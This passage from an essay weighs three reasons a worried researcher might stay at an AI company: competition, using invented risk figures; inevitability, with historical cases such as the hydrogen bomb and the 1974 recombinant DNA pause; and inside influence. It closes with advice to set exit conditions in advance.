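The first is competition. A careful company that stops will lose its best researchers, its income and its influence on policy, and a less careful rival will build the same system a little later. So a person can believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still think it right to race. Invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose the risk is 10% if a careful company leads and 15% if a careless one does, and that by staying in the race the careful company has a 40% chance of leading:

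If it stays: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13%

If it stops: 15%

Staying looks better by two points. But another strong competitor also makes everybody hurry, which leaves less time for safety research. If that adds three points to the risk whoever leads, staying gives a 16% risk, and stopping is better. The argument for staying therefore holds only if the company is clearly more careful than its rivals and speeds them up very little. Companies tend to be confident that they are more careful, but they seldom estimate how much they speed up their rivals. Even when the argument holds, it is a reason to keep up with rivals and press for an agreement, not to go faster than they do.

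The second reason is that somebody else would build it anyway. In an October 2025 essay, the founders of Mechanize argued that technologies arrive once the inventions they depend on exist, that several people often make the same discovery independently, and that societies rarely give up anything with large economic or military benefits. The hydrogen bomb fits this argument well, since Soviet physicists found the same kind of design within a few years. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos also fits, since it had no noticeable effect on the atomic bomb.

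If a researcher declines to build a system and someone else builds it a year later, the refusal has still delayed it by a year, and *Pacing the Frontier* asked for time. Companies also pay enormous salaries to hire particular researchers, which would make little sense if the next candidate were just as good. And when a thousand people each keep working because they expect the others to, they help produce the outcome they call inevitable. Biologists in 1974 could have argued that someone else would do the recombinant DNA work anyway, but they stopped for seven months. However, they had far less money at stake and were a small enough group to persuade by letter.

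The third reason to stay is that only staff can test unreleased models, object to a launch before it happens, or write the policy that later forces a pause, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. If everyone who is worried resigns, people who aren't worried will make those decisions. Outside critics can't answer this argument directly because they can't examine the systems.

Leike and Sutskever had about as much inside influence as a safety researcher could hope for, including a public promise of resources, and it wasn't enough. Staying also changes people. The auditors in the experiment by Bazerman and his colleagues leaned towards a client after merely imagining that they worked for it, and a safety researcher at an AI company has real ties to it through salary, shares and friends. Andrei Sakharov kept his post partly to be useful in a crisis, and spent those years helping to build and test weapons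 whose toll he had calculated.

A builder can guard against this by writing down, before the pressure starts, which actions by the company would make them leave, and showing the list to someone outside it.
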